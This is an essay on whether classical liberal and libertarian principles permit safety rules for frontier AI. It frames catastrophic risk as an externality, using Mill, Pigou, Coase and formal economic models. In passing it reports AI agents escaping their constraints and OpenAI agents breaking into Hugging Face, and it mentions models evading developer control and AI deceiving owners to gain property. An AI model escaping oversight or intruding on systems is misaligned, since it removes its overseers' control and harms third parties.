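# Catastrophic AI Risk as an Externality: What Classical Liberalism Permits

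## The disagreement and the argument in outline

Classical liberalism is a tradition in political philosophy and economics that limits the state mainly to protecting persons, property and contracts under general laws. Libertarianism is stricter and treats individual rights as near-absolute limits on the state. People in both camps distrust officials who direct economic life, and many oppose safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) as a step toward central planning, in which an authority decides what people produce, who produces it and for what ends. Others in both camps answer that a company that exposes strangers to a catastrophe creates an externality, which liberals have long let the state restrain. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the standard example.

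The two sides can read the same rule in opposite ways. In October 2026, news broke that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to test their most powerful models, disclose the results and submit to independent evaluation. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if a federal judge ordered it.

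Critics see duties like these as the beginning of central planning. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues against nationalizing the industry. It counts review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates among the centralized structures that make bottom-up discovery far less likely. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* lists congressional talk of licensing large models alongside the European Union's AI Act and China's demand that AI systems adhere to state ideology. Much of the worry is about what such duties lead to. Leicht's *Locked Down* finds that American officials have often partly reversed their recent moves to restrict access to the strongest models, but that part of each restriction usually remains.

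Defenders compare the duty to test with laws that make a druggist label poison or a factory filter its smoke. The developer, they argue, still decides what to build, for whom and at what price. It must only find out, before other people bear the consequences, whether its product can help someone make a biological weapon. Reading the bills can settle disputes about what the rules say, but not about how officials will use their powers ten years after getting them.

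Some bills are harder to defend than Anthropic's draft. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards, and developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for independent judges. Cruz was also drafting his own catastrophic-risk bill. His objection was about who would hold the power, which is a very old liberal concern.

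### The traditions and their grounds

In American politics the labels "classical liberal" and "libertarian" overlap. Dean Ball, a policy writer, says in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that "classical liberal" describes people with libertarian impulses who have also thought about why a state must exist, for reasons such as defence and a stable business environment. The difference matters here because a near-absolute right leaves less room for trade-offs than a presumption in favour of liberty does.

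Both sides take most of their principles from three writers, who start from different premises. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended freedom by its consequences. He thought that people who choose their own way of life develop their faculties, and that everyone else learns from their experiments. He called this value individuality. Under his harm principle, society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others.

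The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on the knowledge problem. The facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people, many of whom could not put them into words. Prices transmit enough of these facts for people to coordinate without anyone collecting them all. Hayek also argued for an ideal of the rule of law, under which the state coerces people only through general rules, which are laws that it announces in advance, applies equally to all, and does not aim at particular people or results. The economist Daron Acemoglu remarks that Hayek's critique of planning has for decades underpinned objections to "all kinds of regulation", though he thinks AI may have changed the terms of that debate (Acemoglu 2023). But regulation is not the same as planning, and Hayek accepted some regulation.

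In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick began with rights. He held that a person's rights rule out treating that person in certain ways even when doing so would make the world better on balance, so a net benefit does not by itself justify coercion. He asked whether the state may forbid acts that only risk harm and, if so, what it owes the people it restricts.

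Each of them would therefore test a safety rule differently. Mill would ask what harm it prevents and what experiments it stifles. A follower of Hayek would look at the rule's form and at how much an official must know to apply it. Nozick would ask about consent and compensation. A rule could pass one test and fail another, which is one reason people who call themselves liberals disagree about the same bill.

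### Frontier AI and two kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In November 2026 the newest included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both listed among that month's releases in Zvi's *AI #195*. A statute needs a threshold that a court can apply, and legislators have set it by the amount of computation used in training. A Utah bill, HB 286, covered developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, uses the same computing threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances, so such a law will reach more developers as computing gets cheaper, unless someone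 revises the number.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large loss of life or property, for example from an AI-assisted cyber or biological attack. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, told the sceptical interviewer Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he thinks the current trajectory will more likely than not lead to the end of humanity. He also described futures in which people survive on the margins of a society run by machines.

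Ball rejects that picture and still supports regulation. He defines catastrophic risk as extremely damaging events caused by human misuse of a powerful system, and he sets aside the idea that an AI might want to kill or enslave anyone. Anthropic's draft is broader than his definition, since it covers models that evade their developer's control as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, which a single airliner crash can exceed. The case for such a rule therefore does not depend on estimates of the odds of extinction, and most of it would survive if those estimates were discredited.

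### The six premises

The defenders' answer has six premises:

1. The development of frontier AI imposes a real chance of catastrophe on third parties, the people who neither make nor buy the systems.
2. Those people have neither agreed to bear the risk nor received payment for it.
3. Markets will not correct this, and neither will lawsuits after the event.
4. Liberal principles allow the state to use coercion to prevent a risk of this kind.
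5. The proposed safety rules are general rules and not central planning.
6. The rules would do less damage than they prevent.

From these it follows that classical liberal principles permit the state to impose the rules.

Every premise has to hold. If the danger is imaginary, there is nothing to restrain. If outsiders accepted the risk, a liberal has no more reason to intervene than with a climber who knows the mountain. If courts or insurers can already make developers bear the cost, the state has a less coercive remedy. Premise 4 is the main moral claim, because without it officials have no right to act before someone is hurt, even when the risk is real and uncorrected. A state with that right could still use it badly, by planning an industry when it only needed to set limits on it, or by passing a law that does more harm than the disaster it averts.

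The argument needs all six premises, so it is weaker than any one of them suggests. Someone who gives each premise a 90 percent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all six together only about 53 percent. The premises are not independent, though. A graver danger in premise 1 makes it easier to show that a rule does more good than harm, but it also seems to call for a more intrusive rule, which makes premise 5 harder to defend. Krueger, for example, would get rid of giant AI data centres, recent chips and advanced chipmaking methods, and no reading of Hayek would treat that as comparable to a labelling law.

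Rejecting a premise blocks only this argument. Someone might still defend the same rule on another ground, as Ball partly does when he calls national defence a key reason for having a state.

### Where the critics get off

Most open resistance is to premise 1. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a chapter of advice to Congress from a free-market group, treats an "AI apocalypse" as highly speculative. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, grants that AI's harms are widespread and multiplying but denies that any of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Mattila admits that a doomsday is possible but says that nobody has shown him how it would happen, and that where basic freedoms are at stake, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to intervene. These objections mainly concern existential risk, so they may do little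 to refute premise 1. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, for example, dismisses most talk of doom but still says that governments must reckon with what criminals and hostile states could do with the same tools. To defeat premise 1, a critic must also deny the smaller catastrophe, which has become harder since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

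Premise 2 is harder to deny outright. A critic could say that better medicine and cheaper goods will compensate outsiders for the risk. Perhaps they will, but nobody asked the outsiders whether they would accept that exchange.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute also disputes premise 3, since it would have Congress act only where existing law has demonstrably fallen short. Ball replies with an example in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Bankruptcy caps the company's loss at 16 percent of the harm, so the fear of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to take care. The figures are invented and the valuation has since changed, but the gap is so large that even substantial corrections would not close it. From the left, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* goes further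 from the same premise, arguing that the law should require a licence beforehand because no one can pay for an existential harm afterwards. Many liberals who accept Ball's economic argument would stop well short of requiring a licence.

Strict libertarians may reject premise 4, arguing that a risk is not yet an aggression. Mattila objects instead that AI systems are fundamentally code and information, so controls on them go against the spirit of the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech. If he is right, AI should be compared to a printing press rather than a polluting chimney.

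The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has been the most consistent voice on premise 6. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, its analyst Londono (2026) would accept "light-touch" regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Elsewhere Londono warns against rigid rules that could stifle the technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. Ball fears that the national-security agencies will take advanced AI for themselves, an outcome worse than lost growth. He sees this as a reason to write narrow rules early, with private bodies acting as intermediaries between the state and the laboratories. A libertarian who shares his fear can instead oppose even narrow rules, on the grounds that they would give the state a foothold.

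### Permission is not obligation

The conclusion is that liberal principles *permit* the rules, not that they require them. This answers the objection that the state has no business here at all, but leaves open whether it should act and which of several rules it should choose. Mill warned that damage to others can justify interference but does not always do so. Someone might accept all six premises about a modest testing duty and still vote against it because a rival rule is better or the legislature has more urgent work.

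The gap between "may" and "should" depends on the thinker. For someone who judges by consequences, as Mill did, premise 6 is a strong reason to move from "may" toward "should", because it states that the rule leaves people better off. For Nozick, a good balance of harms is a much weaker reason, and a state that forbids a risky act may owe something to the people it restrains.

### The dispute at the end of 2026

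The question became a practical one in the autumn. After a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their constraints, Anthropic and OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier, which Nvidia and Meta did not support, according to *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026). President Donald Trump called some of the fears a "hoax", according to CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House*, and on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with technology executives that relied on companies policing themselves. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities fall short of the 290 House and 67 Senate votes that Wiblin's *A plan for how the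 new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says are needed to override a veto. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, but Utah's HB 286 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Whether Congress will override such state laws is still open. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By early December Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and a new campaign group was calling for a halt to all frontier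 development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

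## Catastrophic risk as a cost borne by outsiders

The standard treatment of external costs comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the track. Because the owners of the woods bear the cost of any fires, the railway takes less care than it would if the timber were its own. Pigou proposed taxing such an activity by the amount of damage it does to others, so that whoever profits from it also faces its full cost. The railway is a closer match for AI than the smoking factory because most sparks land harmlessly, and the railway therefore imposes a risk of damage on its neighbours rather than a certain harm.

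In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase objected that harm of this kind is reciprocal. A fire needs a wood near the track as well as a spark, and a ban on sparks would hurt the railway and its passengers. Coase therefore asked which side could avoid the loss more cheaply. He also showed that if bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who holds which right, the two sides will agree on the cheaper solution themselves, whichever side holds the right. Suppose a spark guard costs $1,000 and prevents $3,000 of expected fire damage. The owner of the woods will pay the railway to fit the guard if the law allows sparks, and the railway will fit it at its own expense if the law forbids them.

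This result, which opponents of regulation often cite, depends on low bargaining costs, and Coase himself thought that regulation could do better than the market where smoke affected a large number of people. An AI catastrophe could affect billions. Suppose a safeguard would save the world's eight billion people $5 billion in expected damage. Each would gain about 63 cents on average, which is less than the time needed to read a contract is worth to most of them. Anyone who refused to contribute would get the same protection as those who paid, so many would refuse. Giving everyone a veto over the AI system's release would not help, because the developer would need every signature and each person could hold out for a large payment. Children could not sign at all, and neither side would know how large the risk was.

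Coase's point about reciprocity still holds, and it should make defenders of AI rules careful about where they place duties. The cheapest precaution against an engineered virus may be for DNA synthesis companies to check what their customers order. The cheapest protection against a cyberattack may be for a hospital to update its own software. A duty on developers makes sense only where they can reduce the risk more cheaply than others can, or can remove a part of it that others cannot. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that AI companies are the best placed to find safeguards that protect third parties, since they can change a system's design and test it before release. He adds that a customer who dislikes a product can go to a competitor, but an outsider has no such leverage.

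Pigou's tax would be hard to set for AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, contrasts it with a carbon tax, because economists can estimate fairly openly how much one more tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, but nobody can do the same for one more decision at an AI laboratory. He would rather make developers pay after harm occurs, but that works only if they have the money to pay.

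### When the damage exceeds the firm

In Dean Ball's cyberattack example in Hyperdimensional, the attack does $5 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $800 billion. If the company could lower the chance of that attack by 0.1 percentage points, the precaution would be worth 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion, to society. The company cannot lose more than it has, so the same precaution would be worth only 0.001 × $800 billion, or $0.8 billion, to its owners. At any price between $0.8 billion and $5 billion, such as $3 billion, society would gain from the precaution but the company would not buy it.

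To state the general condition, let Δp be the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm, c the cost of the precaution, H the size of the harm, and W the value of the firm.

- Society gains if Δp × H > c.
- The firm gains only if Δp × min(H, W) > c, where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two.

As long as H is below W, the two conditions are identical, and a firm that expects to pay for its damage takes the right amount of care. Once H exceeds W, the conditions differ, and lawsuits do not fully deter the firm because it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives this as a reason for adding safety rules to the threat of a lawsuit.

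A firm has even less incentive to take precautions that make a disaster smaller instead of less likely. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a firm, it has no financial reason to care about any further increase. Suppose the attack has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a safeguard would cut the damage from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The safeguard is worth $25 billion to society but nothing to the firm, whose owners lose all $800 billion either way.

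The formula assumes that the victims would win in court, so it can overstate how much a precaution is worth to the firm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, and that a court may find that the developer could not have foreseen a criminal's misuse of it. If the victims have an even chance of winning, the precaution in Ball's example is worth $0.4 billion to the firm instead of $0.8 billion.

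In another respect, the formula is too harsh, because executives have consciences and reputations and would have to live in the world after the attack. One reader of Ball's essay replied that investors and insurers will offer better terms to laboratories they believe to be safe. They probably will, up to a point, but a shareholder can lose only the value of the shares and an insurer only the limit of the policy, so they too have a financial reason to guard against far less than the full $5 trillion. Firms may still take precautions, but the condition implies that the financial motive alone will produce too few, and that something else has to supply the rest, whether compulsory insurance, a tax, a safety rule or Weil's preferred remedy of punitive damages for near misses.

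### Competition between developers

The formula leaves out competition, which can deter even a careful firm from testing. Suppose a month of extra testing lowers the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points and costs $0.5 billion. A firm without rivals would pay for the testing, since it is worth $0.8 billion to the firm. But if a rival would use the month to take customers worth $1 billion in profit, the testing costs the firm $1.5 billion, and it skips the month. The extra $1 billion is a cost to the firm but not to society, because the rival gains it. Every developer faces the same incentive, though if all of them waited a month, none would lose customers to the others.

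van der Merwe and colleagues describe the effect as contagion, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken the others' incentive to be careful. It can travel a long way. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, that Chinese laboratories learn enough from it to approach the frontier, that OpenAI hurries in response, and that OpenAI's hurried system causes harm. No court would hold Meta liable, although its decision raised the risk. The careful firm, meanwhile, bears the danger from its rivals' systems whatever it does about its own.

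A developer can answer that it is safer than its rivals and that everyone is better off if it stays ahead. It may be right, but several developers can believe this, and at most one of them can be the safest. The more serious problem is that a domestic rule binds only domestic firms. If the rival is abroad, the developer may still lose its lead during the month of testing, and the rule will improve safety less than the formula predicts.

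### What the formal models find

Since 2024, economists have built several models of this problem, some of which ask how much risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2025) summarizes his earlier model, in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a single risk of killing everyone. If AI only makes people richer, the case for taking the risk is weaker, because extra money is worth less to people who are already rich and is useless to them if they die. If AI also lowers the death rate, he finds that relatively large risks can be worth taking, because people are then risking their lives for the chance to live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of that model for non-economists, adds the possibility of growth from other sources, which makes high risks harder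 to justify.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, that society discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and that people are realistically averse to risk. A planner acting for everyone's benefit should then allow the technology only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. The difference between this result and Jones's shows how much the acceptable risk depends on what AI would do for survivors. Libertarians who expect AI to cure most diseases can therefore cite a respectable model in support of their position.

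Jones's later paper takes AI's arrival for granted and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety policy, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones then multiplies three numbers:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on safety rises by 1 percent, which he sets at 0.01 or more;
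- the risk itself, 1 percent;
- the value of an average American's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption.

The product is 0.018, so a society should spend at least about 1.8 percent of its income on the problem. His full model gives much larger figures, 15.8 percent in the baseline and 8.1 percent on average across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. All of these estimates leave out the welfare of future generations.

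In a third of those simulations, though, the right amount to spend is zero. This happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is enough to produce this result. A sceptic who puts the risk that low can therefore accept Jones's mathematics and still oppose any spending.

The model also contains no externality. A single representative person pays for the safety measures and enjoys the protection, so the model can show how much a society should want to spend but not how far short a laboratory would fall. Jones brings in outsiders only in his conclusion, where he adds his own judgement that the laboratories' actions clearly have "huge externalities" and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. *The Economics of p(doom)* has a similar gap. It finds that a planner would give up at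 least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the risk, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of that risk, and Growiec and Prettner infer that society underinvests in safety on a "colossal" scale. But the 10 percent is only what removing the risk would be worth, and nobody yet knows how to remove it at any price.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, do put the externality inside the model. Firms in many sectors choose when to switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some of them cannot switch back. Each firm counts only the part of the damage that falls on itself, so it adopts too early. The tax that would correct its choice is

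μλη(δ − γ)Q ÷ (ρ − g).

Here μλ is the current likelihood of the disaster, η is the chance that the firm cannot switch back, δ is the damage to society, and γ is the part of that damage the firm bears. Q is the quality of the new technology, g is the technology's growth rate, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The external cost is δ − γ, so the tax is zero if a firm bears all the damage it does.

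The formula implies that society should adopt a more powerful technology more slowly, because the possible damage grows along with the benefits. In an illustration with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Those figures should not guide a legislature, because Acemoglu and Lensman picked the 20 percent by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk and assumed that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans dropped the assumption about learning in a 2024 paper. If people discover harms by using AI, and can stop using it when they do, faster adoption may be safer.

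The most recent of these models, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), concerns the choice of remedy when a developer can release an AI model to everyone or try it on a limited group first. The developer counts at most its own share of the external harm, while a planner counts the harm to every household. A tax on realised damage would fix the problem if the two agreed about the risk. The paper assumes that the developer is more optimistic than the planner, so it does not expect to pay the tax and releases the model anyway. Charging for expected damage in advance would require the regulator to know what the developer believes, and the developer has a reason to feign pessimism because a pessimist would pay less. The best policy is therefore a mandatory trial, after which the regulator approves or forbids wider release.

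This result is awkward for a classical liberal because it amounts to a licence. It also depends on a strong assumption: Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the planner's beliefs, so a needlessly alarmed regulator counts as correct by definition. Their model has only one developer, so it leaves out the effects of competition. Firms sometimes run limited trials without being required to, and the paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. In the model, too, a developer that suffers enough from the harm itself will test voluntarily, but it will test on too many people and release too readily.

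All of these papers assume the size of the risk. They support the claim that markets will not correct the problem if it exists, but they give no evidence that it exists.

### Losses that come through prices

Economists have distinguished technological externalities from pecuniary ones since Jacob Viner did so in 1931. A technological externality changes what other people can physically have or do, as when a fire burns someone else's wood. A pecuniary externality is a loss that reaches others only through prices and competition, as when an old shop loses sales to a rival.

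The usual reason for ignoring pecuniary losses is that someone else gains what the loser loses. If an AI system cuts the price of a translation from $200 to $20, the translator loses a $200 fee, but the customer keeps $180 and the translator's time becomes available for other work. But Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that pecuniary effects can make an economy less efficient when people lack information or cannot insure themselves, and few translators are insured against losing their work to AI. Liberals also have a reason to ignore pecuniary losses that does not depend on efficiency. A business does not own its customers, so a rival who attracts them takes nothing that belonged to it.

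Lost jobs therefore fall outside the argument for safety rules, however many people lose them. Ball agrees, and strongly opposes regulations or taxes meant to protect jobs from AI. Economists who model AI risk often count job losses. Acemoglu and Lensman, for example, list mass unemployment among the damages their model covers, along with cyberattacks and disinformation. A liberal who uses their conclusion has to exclude unemployment first, which lowers the correct tax. Ball's $5 trillion figure should also be reduced, because when an attack closes one factory and customers go to another, the second factory's gain offsets part of the first one's loss.

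In the hardest case, nobody attacks anyone. AI systems slowly become better than people at every kind of work, then outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, all through contracts that both sides sign freely. People end up owning and deciding almost nothing. Many people who worry about existential risk would count this as a catastrophe. But the loss at every step is pecuniary, meaning that it comes through market prices, so the externality argument gives the state no reason to stop it.

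Two replies reduce the problem. The first is that people own today's AI systems, so the profits go to people, and anyone with land or shares could live on the income. The second is that if the machines gained property by deceiving its owners, that would be fraud, which every liberal state punishes. Neither reply helps someone who owns nothing to begin with, or who sells too early on honest terms. Pecuniary losses can also be severe. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that many labourers starved in the Bengal famine of 1943 because food prices had outrun their wages, with no comparable collapse in the food supply. A liberal can respond to such a disaster with relief or a guaranteed minimum income, or can decide that liberal principles are inadequate to it, but cannot treat it as a form of pollution. The argument for safety rules that covers an AI seizing a power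 grid therefore does not extend to an AI buying one.

### Objections from the other side of the ledger

Innovation benefits outsiders too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and the rest goes mostly to consumers. Perhaps it is therefore fair, or at least efficient, to let developers impose some risk on outsiders. Weil answers that this is a badly aimed subsidy because it rewards developers in proportion to the danger they create. A government can encourage innovation with grants, prizes or tax credits and still make developers bear the cost of harm.

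That answer is convincing for precautions that don't hold back the benefits, such as better security for a model's files, but weaker for those that cause delay. Society's condition should be Δp × H > c + B, where B is the benefit that outsiders lose while they wait. In Ball's example, a safeguard that costs $3 billion meets the condition because its expected saving is $5 billion. If it also holds back a medical tool worth $2.5 billion to patients, it fails. Opponents of long pauses therefore have a strong argument, which would be stronger if they estimated B.

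Another complaint is that almost anything can count as an externality. An ugly house lowers the value of other houses on the street, and a believer may fear that God will punish a whole city for what some of its people do in private. Anyone who wants to restrict a liberty can say that exercising it harms someone. AI researchers and economists have given this complaint some support. Guerreiro and colleagues name political polarisation and false information as external harms, and a state that could tax those would be regulating opinion.

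Defenders of the externality argument need a narrower definition of externality than economists use, and they can find one in the liberal tradition. The harm must reach a person's body or property by a route other than prices or disapproval, and a court must be able to examine the causal claim. An engineered epidemic meets these conditions, while polarisation and divine punishment do not. The thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill stay within these limits because they count only casualties and damage. The risk of an epidemic is harder to classify than an actual epidemic because a court cannot observe a probability.

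The last objection is that a market failure does not show that government will do better, since officials lack information and have interests of their own. It is the objection that economists sympathetic to markets raise most often, and Coase raised it himself. It is correct as far as it goes, since these models assume a benevolent planner and no real agency fits that description. Weil accepts that regulators understand frontier AI less well than the laboratories do, and notes that any programme to reduce the risk, public or private, rests on some estimate of its size. Leaving developers alone also rests on an estimate, because it treats the harm beyond the firm's own worth as zero, and nobody in the dispute defends that figure.

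## Mill on damage and the risk of damage

Economists can show that a developer will take too little care, but a liberal who wants the state to require more care also needs a principle that permits coercion before anyone has suffered harm. In *On Liberty*, Mill twice extended his harm principle from damage to the risk of damage, each time with a limit.

### Definite risk and contingent injury

He did so first in chapter IV, which is mostly about drinkers, gamblers and spendthrifts. People who ruin themselves usually hurt someone else as well, so Mill had to explain how any conduct could be a person's own business. He answered that society may punish the breach of a duty to others but not the vice behind it. A man who squanders the money his children need deserves blame for failing to support them, and would deserve just as much if he had invested it prudently. The law should leave an ordinary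 drunk alone but punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. Mill concluded that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" and enters that of morality or law when it does definite damage, or carries "a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public.

He contrasted this with injury that is "merely contingent" or "constructive". A person causes only this kind of injury if he breaks no specific duty to the public and does not perceptibly hurt any assignable (identifiable) individual. Mill thought society could tolerate such injury for the sake of freedom.

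Mill did not define "definite". A critic of AI rules could take it to mean that the harm must be likely, or that the victims must be identifiable, which the people an engineered virus would kill are not. Mill's example of the drunk policeman counts against both readings. On most nights his drinking does no damage, and nobody knows in advance which citizen will call for help and not get it. The risk seems to be definite because we can say which duty he is neglecting and how that could get someone hurt. The words "or to the public" would also make little sense if every victim had to be identifiable.

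A policeman accepts his duty when he takes the job, though, and an AI developer has made no such commitment. Mill could reply that everyone has a duty not to injure those interests of others that the law or a tacit understanding treats as rights, which surely include life and bodily safety. In chapter IV, Mill left open whether a person breaches that duty by exposing others to a small risk, or only by injuring them.

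The test excludes some arguments for AI rules. A warning that AI will transform society in ways nobody can foresee does not specify a duty or how the injury would occur, so Mill would have to call the injury contingent. Whether warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks pass the test depends on the evidence.

### Whose liberty a trade rule restricts

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that only damage to others, "or probability of damage", can justify interference by society, but that it does not always justify it. Once there is harm, society must still ask whether interfering would do more good than leaving the conduct alone. His first example is competition. Someone who wins a competitive examination, or succeeds in an overcrowded profession, gains by other people's loss, and the losers have no right to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

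By the same reasoning, a translator undercut by AI has no claim. But Mill defended this rule because he thought mankind does better when people pursue their aims undeterred by the losses they cause competitors, and that could stop being true. If AI systems outbid people for nearly everything, a follower of Mill could reconsider the rule, while a liberal who relies only on the point that nobody owns his customers would have no grounds to do so.

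Mill gave producers less protection than people who quote him against regulation may expect. He called trade "a social act" because whoever sells to the public affects other people's interests. He supported free trade on the separate ground that buyers get cheaper and better goods when they are free to buy elsewhere. In his view, restrictions on producers are wrong only because they fail to achieve their purpose, and he thought it undeniable that the state may in principle act against adulteration or protect workers in dangerous occupations. A developer who objects to a testing rule therefore has to show that the rule will not work, and cannot rely on the harm principle to protect its freedom to sell. It also cannot rely on buyers' freedom to go elsewhere, because that freedom does not protect people who are not party to the sale.

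For Mill, a rule raises a question of liberty in the full sense when it makes a product hard to obtain. He objected to the ban on importing opium into China, and to the Maine Law, an American state's prohibition of alcohol, because they restricted buyers. He would be most troubled by an AI rule's effect on users, such as a chemist who can no longer get help with a legitimate experiment. Critics who focus on large developers' compliance costs are making his argument for free trade, which he thought as solid as his argument for liberty but which depends on results.

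Mattila's objection that AI systems are code and information would change this if it succeeded, because Mill defended the expression of opinion much more strictly than trade. Even so, he wrote in chapter III that the law may punish someone who tells an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, though the same opinion should circulate freely in the press. Giving step-by-step help with a virus to a man who has announced that he means to release it is closer to the speech outside the house. A model that anyone can download and query is harder to classify.

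### The poisons passage

Mill explained his view of prevention most fully when discussing the sale of poisons. He wrote that taking precautions against crime is one of the undisputed functions of government, and that an official who sees someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before the crime happens. But the power to prevent is much easier to abuse than the power to punish, because an official can describe almost any legitimate freedom, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier. A chemistry lesson, for example, makes it easier to build a bomb. This warning about abuse is the strongest support in Mill for opponents of AI rules.

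If people used poisons only for murder, he continued, the state could rightly ban their manufacture and sale. But people also buy poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects those buyers too. Mill therefore compared the burdens that different precautions place on honest buyers. The state may require a warning label, since no buyer can wish to remain ignorant of the danger. It must not require a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would always be expensive and would sometimes make the poison impossible to get.

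Mill proposed something between the two, which the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", meaning evidence that the law requires people to create before any dispute arises. For example, the law may refuse to enforce a contract unless the parties signed it before witnesses, so that a court can later tell a real agreement from an invented one. This requirement also discourages people from inventing agreements. Mill knew the idea well because he had edited Bentham's work on judicial evidence as a young man.

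Mill applies the idea to poisons by suggesting a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If there is no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. The register would delay an honest buyer by a few minutes but leave a record that could convict a murderer. Britain's Arsenic Act of 1851 already regulated sales of one poison in this way.

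Mill treated a risk to oneself differently. Suppose a man is about to step onto a bridge that inspectors have found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. An official may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, the official may only warn him, because only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made an exception for children and people who are in no state to think.

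A libertarian could cite Mill's bridge example as a presumption in favour of taking chances, and this presumption does apply to users of AI, such as a man who follows a chatbot's advice about his own diet. But it does not extend to third parties, who are like someone in a boat under the bridge who never decided to cross and gains nothing if the walker reaches the other side.

### From poisons to AI models

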